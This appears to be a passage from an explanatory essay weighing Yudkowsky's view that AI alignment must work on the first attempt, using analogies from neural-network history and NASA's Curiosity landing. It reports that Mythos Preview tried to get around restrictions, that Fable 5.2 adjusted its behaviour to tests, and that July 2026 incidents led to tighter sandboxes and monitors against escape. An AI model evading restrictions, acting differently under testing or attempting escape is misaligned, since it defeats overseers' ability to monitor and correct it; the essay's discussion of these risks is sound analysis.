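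The evidence gives some support to each side. When Anthropic detected Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions, the attempts were never subtle and often failed, which is not how a patient deceiver would act. But a monitor is more likely to notice unsubtle attempts, which weakens this evidence. Fable 5.2's response to one line about a benchmark suggests that newer models adjust their behaviour to tests more than older ones, as Yudkowsky's supporters would expect.

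Yudkowsky uses the history of neural networks to show how slowly a new field can find good solutions. Each unit in a network turns its total input into an output. For decades, most researchers used a complicated S-shaped curve for this, which worked poorly in networks with many layers. A much simpler rule, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, works better. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerous AI to rely on similarly poor early methods.

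Engineers sometimes succeed on their only try. In August 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage, a manoeuvre nobody could rehearse in full on Earth. But the team understood the relevant physics and could test the parts separately. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training determines what a model will do in a new situation, and until they have one, this example favours Yudkowsky's view.

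Even clear warning signs help only if people know how to respond. After the incidents of July 2026, AI companies improved their sandboxes and monitors. These improvements make another escape less likely and easier to notice, but they don't reduce a model's tendency to attempt one.
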